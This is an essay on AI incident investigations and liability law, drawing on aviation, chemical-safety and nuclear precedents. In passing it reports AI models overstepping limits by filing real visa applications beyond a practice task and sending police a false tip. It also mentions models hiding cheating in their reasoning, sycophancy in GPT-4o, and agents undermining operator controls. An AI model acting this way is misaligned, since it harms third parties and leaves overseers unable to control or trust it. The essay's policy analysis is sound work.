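# Designing AI incident investigations that companies will cooperate with

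## Why companies hold back after an accident

An AI incident investigation examines why an AI system caused harm or broke the limits its operator had set. Accident investigators in any field rely on what the people closest to the event tell them, but AI investigators rely on it more because the company that built the system usually holds most of the evidence. That company may face lawsuits, fines or prosecution over what the evidence shows, so it has reason to answer only the questions it is asked. Candour means answering honestly and also volunteering relevant facts, including damaging ones, that investigators would not otherwise have found or asked for.

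### Four inquiries into one accident

Suppose an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own by operating other software, destroys a customer's files. Up to four inquiries may follow.

A safety investigation aims to find out why the accident happened and to prevent the next one. It does not punish or compensate anybody. The US National Transportation Safety Board is the familiar model. Its staff can examine wreckage, demand records and question witnesses, and the board then issues a finding of probable cause and recommendations that have no legal force. Regulatory enforcement aims to establish whether the company broke a rule and to make it comply. Depending on the statute, a regulator can inspect premises, demand documents, impose fines or order a product off the market.

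People who bring a civil suit for compensation after being harmed generally need to show only that their version of events is more likely true than not. AI companies already face such suits. *The Case that Will Rewrite AI Laws in Products Liability?* (Austin, 2026) describes a February 2026 order by a San Francisco court that coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, in which the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT is unreasonably dangerous.

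The purpose of a criminal case is punishment. Prosecutors can use subpoenas and search warrants, but they must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt and, for most offences, a guilty state of mind. On 3 December 2026 the US Attorney General, Todd Blanche, sent federal prosecutors guidance on applying those rules to AI. According to *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* (Robinson, 2026), unexpected behaviour by a system does not create criminal liability by itself, but staff can still be liable if they knowingly took part in a crime or, for some offences, deliberately avoided learning about it. The guidance also tells prosecutors to ask whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of what its people and its AI did.

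All four inquiries draw on the same facts. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) points out that a candid report may set out what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew at the time. People trying to prevent a repeat need this information, but so do plaintiffs and prosecutors trying to prove what the company knew. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviewed reporting systems in nine safety-critical industries and concluded that systems serving both learning and accountability are rare. The two goals tend to require opposite designs. For example, a voluntary scheme run by a regulator will collect little information if those who report expect a fine.

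How much a frank statement to one inquiry can affect another depends on the rules of discovery, privilege and admissibility. Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit when each side can demand documents and testimony from the other. Privilege is a legal right to keep a communication or document out of that process. For example, it ordinarily covers a client's confidential request for a lawyer's advice, but the underlying facts can still be proved by other means. A court will not accept inadmissible material as evidence, but the public may be free to read it, and a claimant's lawyer who has read it knows which documents to demand and which engineer to question.

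### What outsiders cannot see

After an airliner crashes, investigators can gather the wreckage, read the flight recorders and inspect other aircraft of the same type. An AI system running on its developer's servers may leave nothing comparable for outsiders to inspect. The customer has its damaged files and perhaps some logs. The developer has the model, the training data, the transcripts (records of the system's actions and, where kept, its written reasoning) and the staff who remember which warnings they set aside. Some developers publish their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), which lets anyone test the model, but the training data, the transcripts and what the staff remember stay inside the company.

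*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) traces incidents to the system's design and training, its surroundings (an ambiguous task, a faulty tool, a web page containing hostile instructions), and errors in how the agent handled the task. It lists what an investigator would need to tell these causes apart: activity logs, documentation of the system, access to it, and details of the tools it used. Public incident databases rarely contain this material because contributions are voluntary and an agent's chain of thought (its written reasoning) can be sensitive.

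A transcript is also not enough without knowledge of the training. Ezell and colleagues cite research in which penalising models for reasoning about cheating led them to hide the behaviour, so an investigator has to know how a model was trained before relying on its written reasoning. They also describe an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI could only hypothesise that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have combined badly. An outsider without the list of changes could hardly have formed even that hypothesis.

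Sometimes nobody outside the company knows there is anything to investigate. In October 2026 the AI developer Anthropic disclosed that a model under test, told to complete a practice copy of a US visa form, had gone to the live State Department site when the practice copy failed to load. It filed 20 incomplete applications in May and August, and the department processed none of them. Another Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip in July. Hoefer reports that the company detected it in late September and that the police learned of it in early October and then criticised the delay. In both cases, outsiders depended on the developer to notice what its model had done and tell someone.

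The problem is worse for near misses, events that could have become incidents but did not, because they have no victim to complain. Voluntary guidance that three US agencies issued in October 2026 asks developers to share near misses as well as "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls. A control incident counts even when it affects nobody outside the company, in which case the company is the only possible source of information about it.

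Records may also never exist. Under an arrangement called zero data retention, a model's provider does not store prompts and outputs after processing them, with some exceptions. Blanche's guidance gives this as an example of a choice that prosecutors should examine for reasonableness, but Robinson notes that the guidance imposes no new duty to keep records.

### How liability can discourage looking

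Making a company pay for its accidents may discourage it from searching for their causes, even though it would seem to encourage the search. The legal scholar Jennifer Arlen called this problem "perverse effects." *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (Arlen 1994) applied the idea to corporate crime, and *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman 1997) developed it into a comparison of liability rules.

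Arlen and Kraakman start from strict liability, under which a company pays for its employees' wrongdoing however careful it was. Monitoring, investigating and reporting deter some wrongdoing, which lowers what the company expects to pay, but they also make the authorities more likely to learn of the wrongdoing that still happens, which raises it. In their example, a company that does not monitor has five employees who break the law, each with a one in five chance of detection, so it expects to pay one fine. Monitoring reduces the number of violations to three but raises the chance of detecting each one to one in two, so the company expects to pay one and a half fines plus the cost of the monitoring. A larger fine does not help, because it raises the expected fines by the same proportion with or without monitoring.

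A company that investigates an accident and keeps its findings quiet is still exposed, because the government can subpoena corporate records, and neither the firm nor its managers can withhold them by invoking the constitutional right against self-incrimination. Once a wrong has happened, the company has even less incentive to report it, since reporting can no longer deter the wrong but does add to the expected liability. An advance promise to report is therefore weak, because the company will have a reason to break it after a wrong occurs. This problem is directly relevant to voluntary pledges by AI developers.

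One remedy is to prevent a company's own findings from being used against it. Privilege does this by keeping outsiders from obtaining them. Use immunity lets the government obtain the findings and use them against other people, but not against the company. Arlen and Kraakman doubt both. They think it "strains credulity" that companies would report misconduct and trust officials to ignore what they had just learned. Privilege also shelters the individuals responsible, and it makes investigating less risky for the company without giving it a reason to investigate.

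Another remedy is to reduce the fine as detection becomes more likely. If each wrong does harm *h* and the chance of detection is *p*, a fine of *h*/*p* keeps the expected payment per wrong at *h* whatever the company does. In the example, monitoring lowers the fine from 5*h* to 2*h* and the company's total expected payment from 5*h* to 3*h*, so the company saves money by monitoring if it costs less than 2*h*. The company still has no reason to report a wrong that has already happened.

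Arlen and Kraakman generally prefer a mixed regime. A company faces a high penalty by default and a much lower one if it monitored properly, investigated and reported what it found. In one version, a company that monitored well but concealed a wrong pays an added penalty. The less likely discovery is, the larger the discount for reporting must be. Halving the fine for companies that report works only if a silent company faces at least a 50 per cent chance of discovery. If the chance is 25 per cent, the penalty for silence must be at least four times the penalty after a report. The lower penalty never falls to zero, because the company should still bear the cost of the harm it causes.

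Applying the theory to AI raises two difficulties. Arlen and Kraakman wrote mainly about deliberate misconduct by employees, which the prospect of detection can deter, though they extend their analysis to unintentional harms under strict liability. Monitoring an AI agent reduces harm chiefly by letting engineers find and repair faults. The same calculation applies, but the benefit of monitoring depends on how repairable the fault is. The more serious difficulty is that their discounts apply to penalties set by the state. A prosecutor who halves a fine in return for a frank report cannot reduce the damages a jury awards the victims, who may by then have the report.

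In *Behind the Curtain*, the journalists VandeHei and Allen (2026) say they expect companies' chief lawyers to push for less frankness because of the risk of civil claims. "Candor is good for safety but terrible for litigation," they write, since product liability depends on whether a danger was foreseeable and whether the company knew of it. Their news column offers a forecast and does not measure what companies do. They also give the opposing argument, that AI developers who warned often and worked to reduce harm may escape the worst liability.

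### The price of one memo

For a company that already holds damaging evidence, the choice comes down to a short formula:

*Cost of candour = (chance that the evidence reaches claimants if disclosed − chance if withheld) × added expected damages*

In a hypothetical case, an AI agent corrupts the patient records it maintains for a hospital, and the developer faces claims totalling $40 million. An internal memo shows that the developer knew of the risk. The claimants have a 0.3 chance of winning without the memo and a 0.6 chance with it. If the developer stays silent, they have a 0.5 chance of finding the memo anyway, through discovery or a leak. Staying silent here means not volunteering the memo. Destroying it, or refusing a valid demand for it, would be a separate offence against the court's rules.

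If the developer discloses the memo with no legal protection, it expects to pay 0.6 × $40 million, or $24 million. If it stays silent, the claimants have a 50% chance of finding the memo. The expected bill is $24 million if they find it and $12 million if they don't, which averages to $18 million. Disclosure therefore costs the developer $6 million more than silence on average. The formula gives the same answer, (1 − 0.5) × $12 million = $6 million.

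The cost of disclosure depends on how likely outsiders are to find the evidence themselves. If the claimants had a 0.9 chance of finding the memo, disclosing it would cost the company $1.2 million, but at 0.1 it would cost $10.8 million. Disclosure therefore costs the most where investigators have the fewest other sources, as is usually the case with AI. Companies dislike strong discovery, but it lowers the cost of volunteering information because they have less to gain by waiting.

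Arlen's perverse effect appears one step earlier, when the developer decides whether to write the memo. If nobody had studied the risk, and the claimants' chances had stayed at 0.3, the expected bill would have been $12 million. Writing the memo adds $6 million even if the developer stays silent, and handing it over adds another $6 million. Leaving aside the cost of the study, a developer that plans to stay silent gains from studying the risk only if doing so cuts the chance of an accident by more than a third, while one that plans to disclose needs to cut it by more than half. A good safety team might manage either, but a lawyer who sees only the litigation file will notice the memo and not the accidents the study prevented.

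The memo could also increase damages by supporting punitive damages, which VandeHei and Allen say depend on whether a company knew the danger and sold the product anyway. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that around the end of September 2026, several US senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced AI. Users have begun to think about liability too. After the 2026 hack involving OpenAI and the model-hosting company Hugging Face, a hedge fund's technology chief told VandeHei and Allen that the first call after a breach would be to the fund's general counsel.

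The formula leaves out much that matters to a company. Disclosure can damage its reputation and expose trade secrets. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, the policy institute IAPS summarises a paper led by Noam Kolt at the University of Toronto, which would address those worries by limiting who receives sensitive details and using reports that do not identify the developer. Disclosure can also move the share price, a current concern for Anthropic, which filed for a public offering in October 2026. A report may also bring in a regulator that would not otherwise have got involved. But regulators, juries and customers may treat a company more harshly if they discover that it concealed a memo than if it had disclosed the memo voluntarily.

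The value of learning is also missing, and it could be the largest item. The developer gains if the inquiry prevents its own next accident, but other developers, hospitals, insurers and patients also gain and pay the developer nothing. Spending $6 million to prevent a string of similar failures across an industry would be a bargain for society, but the company might still lose money.

Other fields have rules that change different parts of this calculation. Keeping a safety report out of court reduces how much disclosure adds to expected damages. Privilege can also prevent claimants from obtaining the account itself, as peer-review privilege does when doctors confidentially review one another's care. Investigators who establish cause without assigning fault give claimants less to quote. A company admitted to the investigation as a party helps establish the facts, and in return it sees the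 evidence early and can correct mistakes. A safe harbour promises lower liability to companies that report promptly, and other rules penalise companies that withhold information.

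## Keeping accident reports out of court

A safety investigation is less threatening to a company if claimants can't use the investigators' report as evidence. Congress wrote such a rule into the Federal Aviation Act of 1958, and the rule now covers accident reports by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) on every form of transport. The international rules for air accidents instead protect the statements and recordings that investigators collect, and leave each country to decide what its courts may do with the finished report. Neither approach protects a company's own files.

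### What US law shields after a crash

Section 1154(b) of the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation* bars people from putting any part of a National Transportation Safety Board accident report in evidence, or otherwise using it, in a suit for damages over something the report mentions. The section does not stop prosecutors or regulators from using the report, although other rules of evidence may limit what they can do with it. Claimants' lawyers can also still read the report.

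The rule also covers only one kind of report. The NTSB's *Testimony of Board Employees* (2011), Part 835 of the federal transport regulations, distinguishes the Board accident report from the factual accident report. The Board accident report contains the Board's own determinations, including probable cause, and is inadmissible in damages suits. The factual accident report contains the results of the investigator's work. The NTSB does not object to its use in court, and no statute forbids it. In major investigations, where specialists work in groups, each group chairman's factual report is admissible on the same terms.

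Suppose a board with these rules investigated the AI agent that corrupted a hospital's patient records. Its factual report might state that the agent overwrote 4,000 files in fifteen minutes, that an engineer had described the fault in a memo in March, and that nobody had restricted the agent's access afterwards. Jurors could hear all of that, but not the board's conclusion that the developer's failure to act on the memo was the probable cause.

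A lawyer might get round the rule by calling the investigator as a witness, and most of Part 835 exists to prevent this. NTSB staff may describe facts they gathered first-hand if the lawyers cannot reasonably get them elsewhere, but they may not give expert opinions. In damages suits they answer written questions or give a deposition (sworn questioning before trial) and never appear in court. They testify only once per investigation, so the lawyers in every suit over the same crash must share the session. The session normally has to wait until the factual report is in the public docket. The limits on subject matter also apply to former staff. In criminal cases, staff need the General Counsel's permission to testify and must again keep to the facts.

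The NTSB's regulations say these restrictions are meant to save staff time and public money, keep the Board impartial, and respect Congress's wish that it not become entangled in lawsuits or unduly influence them. The regulations do not list encouraging companies and witnesses to be candid as a reason, so anyone who copies section 1154(b) into an AI bill to make developers more frank would be using it for a purpose the NTSB does not claim for it.

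Cockpit recordings get stricter treatment. The Board may not publish the recording of an accident flight, but it must publish the parts of the transcript it considers relevant, either at its public hearing or, if there is no hearing, when most of the factual reports enter the docket. A litigant who wants the recording must ask a judge, who listens to it in private. The judge can order its release only after finding that the available transcript does not give the litigant enough information for a fair trial and that the recording is necessary for one. A litigant can get the unpublished parts of the transcript only if the recording is unavailable. If the judge orders release, the judge must restrict the material to that case and to people who need it there, and can admit it as evidence only under seal. The U.S. Code applies the same rules to recorders in trains and other surface vehicles.

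None of this covers the airline's or manufacturer's own records. Their maintenance logs, emails and test results remain open to discovery even after they give the NTSB a copy. In the earlier hospital example, disclosing the memo cost the developer $6 million more than staying silent. Suppose disclosure also leads investigators to name the developer's inaction as the probable cause, and that letting the jury hear this finding would raise the claimants' chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.7. The developer's expected bill after disclosure would then rise from $24 million to $28 million, which is $10 million more than if it had stayed silent. A rule like section 1154(b) would remove the extra $4 million by keeping the finding out of court, but the original $6 million would remain because the claimants could still show the jury the memo.

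### Protecting the evidence instead of the report

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty on international civil aviation, sets the standard for air-accident investigations, whose only purpose is to prevent further accidents. Its paragraph 5.12 lists the records that a state must not release for other purposes. According to the Court of Appeal's summary in *Scott Hoyle v Julia Mary Rogers and Another* (2014), they include all statements taken by investigators, communications between the people operating the aircraft, medical and private information, and recordings from the cockpit and from air traffic control. The current text also covers the investigators' own analysis and their draft final report.

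A competent authority, often a court, can still release a protected record if it determines that the benefit of disclosure outweighs the likely harm, at home and abroad, to the investigation and future ones. An appendix that the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) added in 2016 sets out how to decide. If somebody wants the record for legal or disciplinary proceedings, the authority must first be satisfied that a material fact cannot be settled without it. The authority then weighs the competing interests, considering factors such as why the record exists, whether the people concerned consent, and whether removing names or restricting access would reduce the harm.

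Under Annex 13, an engineer's statement that the team set aside a warning in March would stay in the investigators' file, whereas the NTSB puts many witness interviews in its public docket, where anybody can read them. The March email containing the warning would not be protected, but claimants would have to find it through discovery, as they would if the engineer had said nothing. The chance that the evidence reaches them is therefore roughly the same whether or not the engineer speaks, which brings the formula's cost of candour close to zero. Some cost remains because the final report may reveal that a warning existed, and claimants will then know what to ask for.

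The promise protects companies less if courts readily set it aside. The leading example is the Supreme Court of Canada's *Canada (Transportation Safety Board) v. Carroll‑Byrne* (2022). In March 2015 an Air Canada flight carrying 133 passengers and five crew hit the ground while landing in snow at Halifax. Twenty-five people went to hospital, according to the court's plain-language summary, *Case in Brief* (2022). Some of the passengers sued the airline, its pilots, Airbus, the airport and others. Airbus then asked for the cockpit audio and transcript, which the Transportation Safety Board of Canada held. The Board and the pilots opposed the request. Requests to open the investigators' file can therefore come from a defendant, such as a company that wants to shift blame onto somebody else.

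Canadian law makes such recordings privileged unless a court finds that the public interest in the proper administration of justice outweighs the privilege. The judge who heard the request listened to the recording in private and ordered its release under strict conditions, including that the recipients destroy it when the case ended. The Supreme Court upheld the order seven to two. Writing for the majority, Justice Kasirer weighed the recording's relevance, value as proof and necessity against pilot privacy and aviation safety. A recording that is merely helpful does not pass this test. Memories always have gaps, and a litigant must first try to fill them from other sources, for example by letting the pilots refresh their memories from the Board's report.

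Airbus succeeded because the gaps in the crew's memory concerned issues central to the case. The crew could not remember whether they had received weather updates, or whether they had discussed using another runway or diverting. Airbus also pointed out that the Board had relied on the recording in its public report, and the court accepted this as a proper way to show that the recording mattered. So the more heavily investigators rely on a protected record, the easier it is to argue for its release.

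The Supreme Court of Canada accepted that pilots may speak less freely if courts routinely release recordings, but warned that this risk is easy to exaggerate. It gave no weight to the Board's further argument that pilots might start erasing recordings, reasoning that a privilege cannot rest on the prospect that people would otherwise break the law. The Board's witness had mentioned "a number" of cases in which pilots may have erased or overwritten data, but did not know whether any had done so deliberately. The two dissenting judges agreed with much of the test but thought the first judge had misapplied it, partly by counting the deterrent value of class actions in favour of release. They would have sent the request to a different judge. The international pilots' federation deplored the decision in a statement reprinted by Grams luftfartsblogg (2022), a Norwegian aviation blog.

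An AI agent's transcript resembles a cockpit recording, since it may be the only full account of what happened and investigators will probably rely on it heavily. The court's answer about erasure is harder to apply to transcripts, because pilots who wipe a recorder defeat a device that the law requires, while a developer may be free to keep no transcripts. If lawmakers protected transcripts and courts then released them often, developers could lawfully respond by keeping fewer. A rule protecting transcripts would also need to require developers to keep them.

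English judges have guarded witness statements more closely. In August 2015 a vintage jet crashed onto a road during an air show at Shoreham and killed eleven people. Police investigating the pilot asked Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) for the pilot's statements, the results of tests and experiments, and film from cameras in the cockpit. In *Chief Constable of Sussex v Secretary of State for Transport* (2016), the High Court released only the film. The judges thought releasing the statements would plainly deter people from speaking candidly to investigators, who, unlike the police, can compel answers. The police could have their own experts repeat the tests. The cameras were on board for private and commercial purposes, not because safety rules required them, so releasing the film threatened future investigations less.

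On the same day, the court decided a dispute about a 2014 helicopter crash in Norfolk that killed four people. The coroner, an official who inquires into unexplained deaths, had ordered the AAIB to hand over the cockpit recording. In *R (Secretary of State for Transport) v HM Senior Coroner for Norfolk* (2016), the judges held that the coroner had no power to do so because only the High Court could weigh such a request. They added that coroners should generally accept the AAIB's findings and not investigate the same questions again unless there is credible evidence that its investigation was incomplete, flawed or deficient. A similar rule would also help witnesses to AI incidents, because decisions about disclosure are easier to predict when a single senior court makes them all than when any coroner or local judge can order it.

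### The claimants' objection

Shielding a report burdens the people who have been harmed, because they have to prove again, at their own expense, what a public body has already worked out. The English courts took this objection seriously in *Rogers v Hoyle*, which concerned the crash of a Tiger Moth biplane in May 2011. The passenger, Orlando Rogers, died, and his mother and sister sued the pilot, Scott Hoyle. The AAIB's published report concluded that somebody had flown a loop too low to recover from the spin that followed, and that the pilot lacked training in getting this type of aircraft out of a spin. Hoyle denied attempting a loop and asked the court to exclude the report.

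In the 2013 High Court judgment, Mr Justice Leggatt admitted the whole AAIB report as evidence. The family could in principle have traced the eyewitnesses, summoned an inspector and hired an expert in each discipline the AAIB had consulted, but this would have taken a great deal of time and money, and no one could repeat the inspection that began straight after the crash. The Court of Appeal agreed in March 2014. Bevan (2014), in *Rogers and another v Hoyle [2014] EWCA Civ 257* quotes the court's observation that most potential civil claims from aviation accidents settle on the basis of AAIB reports.

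The legal obstacle was an old rule that one court's findings are not evidence in another, because a fair trial requires the judge hearing the case to decide it. Leggatt held that the rule does not apply to accident investigators, who use their own observations and expertise rather than only weighing what others present to them. Sheehan (2014) explains in *Court of Appeal clarifies law on expert evidence* that the appeal judges still considered opinions on matters that need no expertise inadmissible, but said the trial judge should normally read the whole report and ignore them. This approach works better in England, where a judge usually decides such a case alone, than in the United States, where a jury might treat a national board's finding as conclusive.

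Hoyle's lawyers also argued that witnesses would stop helping investigators if reports were admissible. Leggatt thought excluding the reports was more likely to deter them. Witnesses fear being called to court or sued, and the law already deals with this by keeping names out of reports and protecting the underlying records. If reports were inadmissible, lawyers would have a greater need to identify contributors and a stronger argument for opening those records. On appeal, the Department for Transport and the airlines' trade association both supported exclusion. According to HFW's *Landmark English Court of Appeal decision upholds admissibility of accident investigation reports* (2014), the court replied that litigants had long built their cases on AAIB reports without any apparent harm to the AAIB's work. This is fairly weak evidence, since there is seldom any sign that a witness has left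 something out. But the court also noted that the AAIB gets a high degree of cooperation and hardly ever has to use its powers of compulsion.

Under British law, the parts of marine accident reports that rest on inspectors' powers of entry are inadmissible in proceedings about blame unless a court decides otherwise, but air accident reports have no such protection. Judges have complained for decades about the exclusion of reports from shipping cases. In 1952 Mr Justice Devlin had to decide why a ship had sunk, without reading the official inquiry's conclusion. He remarked that it would be unsatisfactory if his answer differed from that of an experienced commissioner.

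The American answer to the claimants is that they lose only the investigators' conclusion, because the factual reports stay usable in court and lawyers can question the investigators about what they saw. This also answers much of Leggatt's worry that excluding reports drives lawyers towards the witnesses. Claimants still have to pay experts to explain what the facts mean, and in an AI case that could be the expensive part. An aviation expert can work from photographs of a broken wing, but an expert on an AI system may need to run the model under the conditions of the incident, which only the developer may be able to arrange. If lawmakers made an AI board's conclusions inadmissible, the American answer would be sound only if the board's factual report included its test results and enough of the transcript for somebody else to analyse.

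### Why Transocean still refused

Barring the use of a report in lawsuits does not guarantee that companies will cooperate, even when investigators subpoena them. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial chemical accidents, has a rule much like the NTSB's that bars anyone from using its conclusions, findings or recommendations in a suit for damages over the accident. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed eleven workers and began a huge oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. Transocean, the rig's owner, resisted the board's subpoenas.

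Transocean argued that the Chemical Safety Board had no jurisdiction. Congress had barred the board from investigating marine oil spills and had limited it to accidents at a "stationary source", which the company said a floating rig was not. In *United States v. Transocean Deepwater Drilling* (2014), a divided panel of the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against the company more than four years after the explosion. The majority reasoned that the inquiry concerned the release of gas and the explosion as well as the spill, and that the rig was stationary while it was attached to the well.

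The inadmissibility rule gave Transocean little reason to cooperate. The subpoenas demanded the company's own evidence, but the rule protected only the conclusions the Chemical Safety Board might draw from it. The rule also did not apply to the criminal investigation Transocean was facing. In 2013 the company pleaded guilty to an environmental offence and agreed to pay $1.4 billion in civil and criminal penalties. Transocean might have fought the subpoenas under any rules, however, and one company's refusal does not prove that inadmissibility never helps.

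Companies could challenge an AI board in similar ways. The law creating the board would have to define "AI system" and "incident", and a developer could use any unclear term to refuse a subpoena, arguing that the fault lay in a customer's ordinary software or that its model had worked as designed. The delay could do more damage than it did in the Gulf, because the developer may have changed or withdrawn the model by the time a court rules.

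### Keeping voluntary reports from the public

Companies that volunteer information to a US agency also worry about journalists, campaigners and competitors, who can request the agency's records under the Freedom of Information Act. Rules on admissibility do not prevent these requests. The most important precedent on voluntary safety reports is *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), decided by the full federal appeals court for the District of Columbia.

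After the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979, American electricity companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to collect and analyse reports of problems at their plants. The institute gave copies to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) on the understanding that the agency would not publish them without permission. Critical Mass, a campaign group, asked for the reports, and the NRC refused, citing an exemption for confidential commercial information. At the time, courts required an agency claiming this exemption to show that disclosure would probably either impair its ability to obtain such information in future or cause substantial competitive harm.

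The court kept that test for information that companies have to provide. For information they volunteer, it adopted an easier test that lets an agency withhold anything the provider would not customarily release to the public. The majority reasoned that a company free to say nothing will stop reporting if its reports become public. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, then a judge on that court, dissented, objecting that the new test gave too much weight to an industry's own habits and left judges too little to check. Her objection has some force for safety reports, since an industry can make its failures confidential by never publishing them. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the US Supreme Court broadened the exemption further by dropping the requirement of competitive harm, at least where the owner keeps the information private and the government has promised to do the same.

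This precedent bears directly on the voluntary guidance of October 2026, in which three US agencies asked AI developers to share near misses. A developer that has always kept such reports to itself has a good argument that an agency can withhold them. The argument may be weaker for a developer that regularly publishes accounts of its models' failures, because it can less easily claim that it customarily keeps this kind of information private. The more open company could therefore get less protection, even though the rule is meant to encourage reporting. An agency could reduce the problem by promising in writing to keep specified details confidential, such as the technique that got past a safeguard, and publishing the rest.

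The exemption has no effect on discovery. It lets the NRC refuse a campaign group's request for a report, but it does not entitle a power company to withhold its own copy from someone suing it. The same would apply to an AI developer's near-miss reports. After an accident, claimants could ask the developer for every earlier report of a similar failure and use them to argue that it knew of the danger.

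## Separating the cause of an accident from fault

Investigators can also make candour less risky by not assigning fault. Under ICAO's *Annex 13* (2024), the only purpose of an air-accident investigation is prevention, not apportioning blame or liability. US regulations, reproduced in FindLaw's *Nature of investigation*, describe NTSB inquiries as fact-finding proceedings with no adverse parties. The Board does not conduct them to determine anyone's rights, liabilities or blame. Senator Ed Markey's AI incident bill also has a no-fault clause. The hope is that people will explain a mistake more fully to investigators who will not judge them for it.

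A finding about cause can sound much like a finding of fault. The crash of ValuJet flight 592 is a useful test of the distinction because the NTSB determined its cause and federal prosecutors then put one of the companies involved on trial.

### How the NTSB explained the crash

On 11 May 1996 a ValuJet DC-9 caught fire and crashed in the Florida Everglades about ten minutes after leaving Miami, killing all 110 people on board. Its cargo included old chemical oxygen generators, canisters that supply passengers' masks when a cabin loses pressure. The reaction that makes the oxygen also gives off great heat. SabreTech, a repair company, had taken the generators out of other ValuJet aircraft and sent them for loading without the safety caps that would very likely have stopped them from going off.

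The NTSB's *In-Flight Fire and Impact with Terrain* (1997) lists three probable causes. SabreTech failed to prepare, package and identify the oxygen generators properly. ValuJet failed to oversee its contract maintenance properly. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, failed to require smoke detection and fire suppression in that class of cargo hold. The Board listed other failures as contributing factors, including the FAA's inadequate response to earlier generator fires.

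The Board found, in effect, that SabreTech did not package and label the generators properly and that this helped cause the fire. That finding can be true even if SabreTech was not negligent. To find the company negligent, a court would have to conclude that it owed the passengers a duty of care, that it took less care than a reasonable repair company would have taken, and that it must therefore compensate the families.

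The Board's detailed findings include examples where cause and fault differ. SabreTech's workers broke maintenance procedures by putting the wrong tag on the generators, but the Board thought this probably did not contribute to the generators being loaded. The Board also concluded that the flight would probably not have crashed if the FAA had required detection and extinguishing systems, as the Board had recommended in 1988. Yet US law generally shields the government from damages suits over policy choices of that kind.

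The Board did not keep cause and fault entirely separate. It found that the ramp agents and crew were "not unreasonable" to accept the cargo given what they knew, which is close to the test for negligence. The phrase "failure to properly" also implies that somebody did not meet a standard. A claimant's lawyer could turn the probable-cause statement into an allegation with very little editing, even though the jury would never see the original.

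The separation is clearest in the recommendations, which go to whoever can prevent a repeat. The Board sent its ValuJet recommendations to the FAA, to the agency responsible for hazardous-materials rules, to the airlines' trade association and to the US Postal Service. It sent none to SabreTech or ValuJet. It included the Postal Service, which had no part in the crash, because the investigators had noticed that undeclared hazardous goods could also reach passenger aircraft in the mail.

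The NTSB observed that an inspector might have noticed the missing caps if the work card for removing the generators had required an inspector's signature. An AI board could similarly find that an agent could not have overwritten patient records if a second person had needed to approve the change. That finding would be just as useful to other hospitals whether or not the developer had been careless.

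### The prosecutor's version

The NTSB does not write safety rules or punish people who break them. This made it easier for the NTSB to name the FAA as a cause, since an FAA inquiry would have had to criticise the FAA's own decisions. ICAO's *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2015) likewise requires any proceedings about blame or liability to be separate from the safety investigation, though both can concern the same people and events.

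In 1999 a federal grand jury indicted SabreTech and three of its employees. The Eleventh Circuit's *United States of America v. SabreTech, Inc* (2001) recounts what happened in the hangar. When a mechanic noticed that the generators had no shipping caps and asked his supervisor about them, the supervisor told him to set the generators aside and keep working. The mechanics wrapped the cords around the firing pins and taped them down, and the boxes then sat in the hangar for six weeks. A shipping clerk repacked them in bubble wrap, and the shipping ticket described the contents as "Oxy Canisters Empty".

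The jury acquitted SabreTech of conspiracy, making false statements and wilfully breaking the rules on packaging and labelling hazardous materials. It convicted the company on eight counts of recklessly causing hazardous materials to be transported and one count of wilfully failing to train its staff. The trial judge imposed a $2 million fine and about $9 million in restitution. EHS Today described SabreTech as the first US aviation company convicted of crimes related to a commercial jet crash.

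The appeal court threw out the eight recklessness convictions because prosecutors had relied on the wrong regulations. The government had issued those regulations under a statute that punished only wilful violations, and the recklessness offence applied to regulations issued under a different statute. The judges therefore never decided whether the evidence proved recklessness. They upheld the training conviction, because the company had a manual on hazardous materials and several employees testified that they had received no training. Although they left the company with this conviction, the judges wrote that the repair staff "committed mistakes, but they did not commit crimes".

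None of this affected the NTSB's account of the cause. The criminal case depended on what people knew and intended, and on which statute each regulation was issued under. A safety investigator has to ask what people knew, because ignorance may need fixing, but has no reason to ask about the statutes.

For witnesses, though, the separation was much less complete, because the NTSB's promise not to assign blame binds only the NTSB. According to the Transportation Department inspector general's *Oral Arguments Presented in SabreTech Appeal* (2001), the office's investigators helped the prosecutors during the appeal. FreightWaves reported that Florida also brought murder and manslaughter charges, which it agreed to drop after the appeal. A mechanic talking to the NTSB in 1996 had no assurance that criminal charges would not follow. Section 1154(b) does not restrain prosecutors, who can also read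 the interviews in the Board's public docket.

### Who draws the line

Few safety specialists want to excuse everything. The psychologist James Reason argued for a "just culture", which *Human error* (Reason, 2000) describes as a shared understanding of where to draw the line between blameless and blameworthy actions. Workers can report honest errors without punishment, but they are not protected if they were reckless or concealed what happened.

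In his foreword to GAIN's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), a guide from an international network of aviation organisations, Reason explained why he preferred this to the "no-blame culture" of the 1990s. Under no-blame, he argued, organisations had failed to confront people who wilfully, and often repeatedly, took dangerous risks, and managers had no proper way of telling culpable acts from innocent ones. Reason thought that organisations that had tried to draw this line judged only about 10 per cent of the actions behind bad events culpable. If so, staff could in principle report the great majority without fear. But the figure is a general impression rather than a measured rate, and it reassures only staff who are fairly sure their own actions would be judged blameless.

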